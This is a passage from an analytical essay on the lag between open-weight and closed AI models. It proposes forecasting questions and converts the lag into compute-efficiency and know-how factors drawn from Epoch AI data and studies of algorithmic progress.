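> Suppose that by the end of 2028 a company publishes the full recipe of a closed model that led the ECI at some point in the previous 12 months. How many months longer or shorter will open-weight models' average lag be in months 7 to 12 after publication than in the 6 months before it?

The model has to be a recent leader because otherwise companies could publish only what rivals already know. A checklist should define "full recipe" and cover data sources and their exact proportions, architecture, settings, the order of stages, and the tasks and scoring used in reinforcement learning. Two judges named in advance should decide whether a publication meets the checklist. The delay before the second measurement gives open developers time to train and release a model.

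The rules must also set one method for measuring the lag. Switching between Epoch AI's lenient and strict standards alone changes the result by two months, so a change of method could easily hide the effect of publishing a recipe. The organizers should save a copy of the ECI method and use the strict standard throughout.

Forecasters should also say how much they expect the lag to change over the same period if no company publishes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they expect it to fall by three months with publication and by one month without. The recipe would then account for two months of the lag, or a factor of about 1.7 in effective compute. This estimate would still miss tacit knowledge, and it could be too low if companies publish mainly when rivals are about to catch up anyway. If no company publishes, the forecast that assumes publication can't be scored.

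The second question removes the wait for chips:

> The next time a company with a closed flagship model releases an open-weight model whose training compute estimate Epoch AI rates as "confident", how many months will pass before a fully open model trained with no more compute scores at least as high on the ECI?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows that such releases happen. Requiring a fully open model ensures that the successful recipe is public, and the compute limit prevents its developers from making up for weaker methods with more chips. The compute figure must include the compute used to train any earlier model they built on. The developers must also say whether they trained on closed models' outputs, so that the organizers can record a separate result for models trained without them. If no model has succeeded after 36 months, the answer is "more than 36".

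Closed companies may keep their best methods out of models they give away, so a short delay wouldn't prove that they have few secrets. A long delay might only mean that nobody with a public recipe tried to train a model of that size, much as Meta seems to have waited before replicating GPT-3.

The form of the question can also matter. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in how many years there would be a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task, the combined answer was 17 years. When they named future years and asked for the probability by each one, the combined answers put the 50% chance 34 years away. Half of the respondents should therefore estimate how many months it will take to reach fixed probabilities, and the other half should give probabilities for 6, 12 and 24 months. Once the outcomes are known, the organizers can use each respondent's accuracy to help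 weight their answer about K, which nobody can check directly.

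## Why do the estimates disagree, and can they share one scale?

The estimates disagree mainly because the methods measure different things, and only some of the results convert into a common unit. Converted to a compute factor, the measured lag implies that closed developers get somewhere between a quarter as much and almost four times as much out of their training compute as open-weight developers do. This range includes 1, so we can't tell from these inputs which side has the better know-how.

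| Method | Quantity measured | Unit | Main result | Key assumption | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication lag | Overall ratio G | Months | 6 to 8 in mid-2026 | Scores reflect ability equally well on both sides | Too short |
| Equal training compute | K/D | Compute factor | OpenAI 1.5 or 24 times as efficient as Alibaba, depending on the sample | Outsiders' compute figures are right | Unclear for K/D; too small for K |
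| Ablations | Value of single public components | Compute factor | Mostly under 1.5 | Small runs predict large ones | Too small, because hidden components are missing |
| Reproductions | Effect of omitted details | Benchmark points | 17 points on AIME 2024 | The outsiders made no mistakes of their own | Too large in this case |
| Distillation experiments | D | Compute factor | Perhaps 2 to 5 | DeepSeek's student models are typical | Probably too large |
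| Transparency scores | Number of disclosures | Points | On training, OpenAI 1 of 30 and DeepSeek 10 of 30 | Every disclosure is worth the same | Unknown |
| Expert judgement | K | Compute factor | No survey yet | Respondents know both sides | Unknown |

The estimates disagree partly because the choice of baseline matters. The regression gives a factor of 1.5 against Alibaba but 10 against small developers. The dates also differ, since the regression's data end in March 2025 and the lag is for models from 2026.

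### From points to months

The best ECI score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year. At that pace, closed developers need 6.4 to 6.9 months to gain the 8 points that separated them from open-weight developers in early 2026:

8 / 15 × 12 = 6.4 and 8 / 14 × 12 = 6.9

Epoch AI calculated a lag of 4 months from the same scores, or 6 months under its stricter rule. The conversion matches the 6-month figure. At 14 points a year, a 4-month lag would mean a gap of only 4.7 points.

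The conversion also depends on the period used to measure the pace. The score rose by 8.2 points in the 259 days between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or 11.6 points a year. At that pace, the same gap equals 8.3 months. At the usual pace, Epoch AI's interval of 7 to 11 points for the gap equals 5.6 to 9.4 months. A range of 4 to 9 months therefore covers most of the disagreement about general capability.

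### From months to compute

To convert a lag into a compute factor, we need to know how fast the closed frontier's effective compute grows. If it multiplies by g each year, a lag of L months corresponds to

G = g^(L/12)

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a growth rate of 4.5-fold a year for frontier training compute. Rounding this to 5, and assuming that better methods save a further factor of 3 to 6 a year, gives a g of 15 to 30:

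| Lag | G if g = 15 | G if g = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 9 months | 7.6 | 13 |

The ECI offers a partial check. If 14 points a year correspond to 15- to 30-fold growth in effective compute, a tenfold increase adds 9.5 to 12 points. Meta's model families gained between 6.5 and 15 points per tenfold increase, so the assumption is plausible, but its range is narrower than theirs. Converting the 8-point gap with Meta's full range gives a G between 3.4 and 17.

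### Solving for K

The accounting identity K = G × D / C also requires the compute ratio C and the gain from closed models' outputs D. Epoch AI lists 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. The ratio is 11, so 10 is a reasonable illustrative value for C. With D between 1 and 3, the extremes are

K = 2.5 × 1 / 10 = 0.25 and K = 12.8 × 3 / 10 = 3.8

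A six-month lag shows how K can be below 1. If compute grows fivefold a year, closed leaders used 2.2 times less compute six months ago than they do now. Open developers match the closed models of six months ago with a tenth of today's closed compute, which is 4.5 times less than the closed leaders needed at the time. Six months of better methods account for a factor of 1.7 to 2.4. The remaining factor of 1.8 to 2.6 must come from distillation, better know-how on the open side, or an error in C.

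To see which input matters most, take a lag of 7 months, a g of 20, a C of 10 and a D of 2. K is then 1.1. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Input changed | Range | K | Ratio of highest to lowest K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio C | 3 to 30 | 3.8 to 0.38 | 10 |
| Yearly gain from methods, wide range | 2× to 50× | 0.77 to 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Lag | 4 to 9 months | 0.54 to 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Gain from outputs D | 1 to 3 | 0.57 to 1.7 | 3 |
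| Yearly gain from methods, narrow range | 3× to 6× | 0.97 to 1.5 | 1.5 |

C affects the answer most, but the first calculation held it fixed. The wide range for C is realistic, because Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 "speculative" and has none for GPT-5.5. Its equally speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4 is 86 times its figure for Kimi K2.5. With the other inputs at their central values, K is 1 when C is 11.5, which is almost exactly the ratio of Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5 to its figure for Kimi K2.5. A modest error in the GPT-5 figure can therefore change whether closed developers appear to know more or less than open ones.

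Three other results can go on the same scale. The first is the 8-point gap, converted with Meta's range of slopes. The second compares GPT-5 with Kimi K2.5, which scored 1.8 points lower, and adjusts for 173 days of improvement in methods between the two releases. The third is the regression's comparison of OpenAI with Alibaba.

| Route | K if D = 1 | K if D = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of 4 to 9 months, C = 10 | 0.25 to 1.3 | 0.74 to 3.8 |
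| Gap of 8 ECI points, C = 10 | 0.34 to 1.7 | 1.0 to 5.1 |
| GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, C = 11 | 0.22 to 0.31 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
| Regression, OpenAI and Alibaba | 1.5 to 24 | 4.5 to 72 |

The first two rows agree closely, but they use the same scores and the same C, so their agreement is little evidence that either is right. The regression gives much higher values, but its compute figures for closed models are guesses too, and its margin of error is wide enough to include the other rows. The estimates can therefore share a scale, but they are too imprecise for us to tell whether they conflict.

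### Competing rates of progress

Estimates of how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from about 1.3-fold to 60-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives about 3-fold for pre-training between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives 6-fold in its main analysis, and its estimates from different model families range from 2-fold to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025.

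In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviews these studies and guesses that the rate is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from a well-tuned Transformer, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved compute efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. The last column shows what each rate would mean for a six-month lag if compute also grows fivefold a year.

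| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | G for a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithm | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training | 3 | 3.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6 | 5.5 |
| Ho's guess | All training | 10 | 7.1 |
| MIRI, median | Catching up | 16 | 8.9 |
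| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up | 60 | 17 |

Unlike most of the others, Scher measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is the gain in capability that leading developers get from better methods with a given amount of compute. Catching up can be faster because followers know that the result is possible and can train on the leader's outputs.

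Estimates can differ greatly even within one dataset. The 7.5-fold shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found works out to about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of their first and last periods. But the least compute any main developer used to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold with small developers included. The larger numbers are based on the most efficient model at each date, which may have learned from a bigger model.

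Converting a lag into G requires the frontier rate, because G measures how far the closed leaders have moved ahead. Using Scher's 60-fold rate and then multiplying by D would count distillation twice. The 3- to 6-fold range seems better, though Ho's 10-fold rate is also defensible because it includes post-training.

Some models also catch up with less training compute by using more compute when they answer. Scher compares two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, beats Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction a year. But it reasons at length before answering, so it uses many more tokens and costs more to run.

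### Why the same models give different rates

Scher's method takes a capability level, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and fits a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute falls. Few models qualify at each level, so the estimates vary widely, from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. Their median is 16-fold. An average that gives more weight to the levels he trusts most is 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. The choice of average alone changes the result by a factor of more than three.

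GPT-5 and Grok 4 show how the method can fail. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve 244 million-fold (5¹²) in a year. More likely, xAI had used its compute inefficiently.

A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models with unusually high compute, had driven the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted average fell only from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic and Scher disagreed much more about the method than about the likely pace of catching up. The critic's own forecast implied that the minimum compute needed to reach one high capability level would fall 13-fold in a year, compared with Scher's 20-fold.

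The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses 12 of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, then attributes the rest of a model's score to the quality of its methods. The result therefore depends heavily on those 12 models. A different statistical fit in the paper gives 20-fold a year, and a version of the method that fits a line to each capability level gives about 10-fold. The main analysis also leaves out models known to be distilled, but this seems to matter less than one might expect, because results in the appendix are similar when those models are included.

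A more serious problem for measuring the knowledge gap is that some of these models assume all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which means assuming that K is 1. Ho acknowledges that one of his own papers does this, and reports an argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. The direction of the bias depends on who has the better methods. If closed developers have both more compute and better methods, the models will attribute some of the gains from methods to compute, and their estimates of the rate of progress, G and K will all be too low. The conversion is therefore most likely to miss a knowledge gap when the gap is large.

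The rate of progress also depends on the scale of training. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress over ten years could be as little as 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year. They also extrapolate to 10²³ FLOP, and Ho converts that result into a rate of 2.2-fold a year. The ECI paper has too little data to test for this effect.

Two comparisons with older OpenAI models also suggest modest rates:

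- A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. After taking out a sixfold fall in hardware costs, the remaining factor of about 100 over seven years works out to 1.9-fold a year.
- OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b far outperforms GPT-3 on MMLU with about the same training compute, from which Ho derives 2- to 5-fold a year.

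Averaging the studies doesn't resolve their disagreement. Tadepalli pools four estimates that range from 9% to 3.2-fold a year and gets 2.5-fold. He gives half the weight to an estimate of how quickly the compute needed to run models has fallen, because he wants to know how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. Those weights would make little sense for comparing training recipes.

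### What has no exchange rate

Transparency scores can't be converted into compute, but disclosures can make the other conversions more precise. If OpenAI published GPT-5.5's training compute, most of the tenfold uncertainty in C would disappear.

Tacit knowledge is part of K, but it also affects the risk of failure, which a ratio describes badly. Suppose an experienced team succeeds in nine training runs out of ten and a newcomer in one out of two. On average, the newcomer needs 1.8 times as much compute per success. But a newcomer with enough compute for only one run has a 50% chance of ending up with no model.

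The identity misclassifies some know-how as training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work constantly to keep ever larger clusters busy. A company that raises its chips' output from 40% to 60% of their theoretical speed can perform 1.5 times as many operations in the same time. This gain comes from skill, but it raises C and leaves K unchanged.

Compute factors fail completely when the old method can't reach the new result. Take an invented pair of methods:

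| Target score | Compute, old method | Compute, new method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 35% | 20 | 6 | 3.3 |
| 45% | never reaches it | 12 | none |

The factor grows as the target approaches the old method's ceiling, and it is undefined above that ceiling. The same essay lists several advances as impossible to express as efficiency, including training on human feedback, reasoning, the ability to process images and tool use.

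Ho notes that distillation can reduce the compute needed to reach a capability level that some model has already reached, but can't make higher levels reachable. D should therefore shrink towards 1 as an open developer's model approaches the capability of its teacher model, but the identity treats D as constant.

Time is a more useful unit for such advances. Ho estimates that the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in compute on tests such as GPQA and MATH, where ordinary models were also improving. If ordinary models could not learn a task at any scale, the gain on that task could not be expressed as a multiple of compute. DeepSeek took 4.3 months to match o1-preview, and that delay can be measured whether or not a compute multiple exists.
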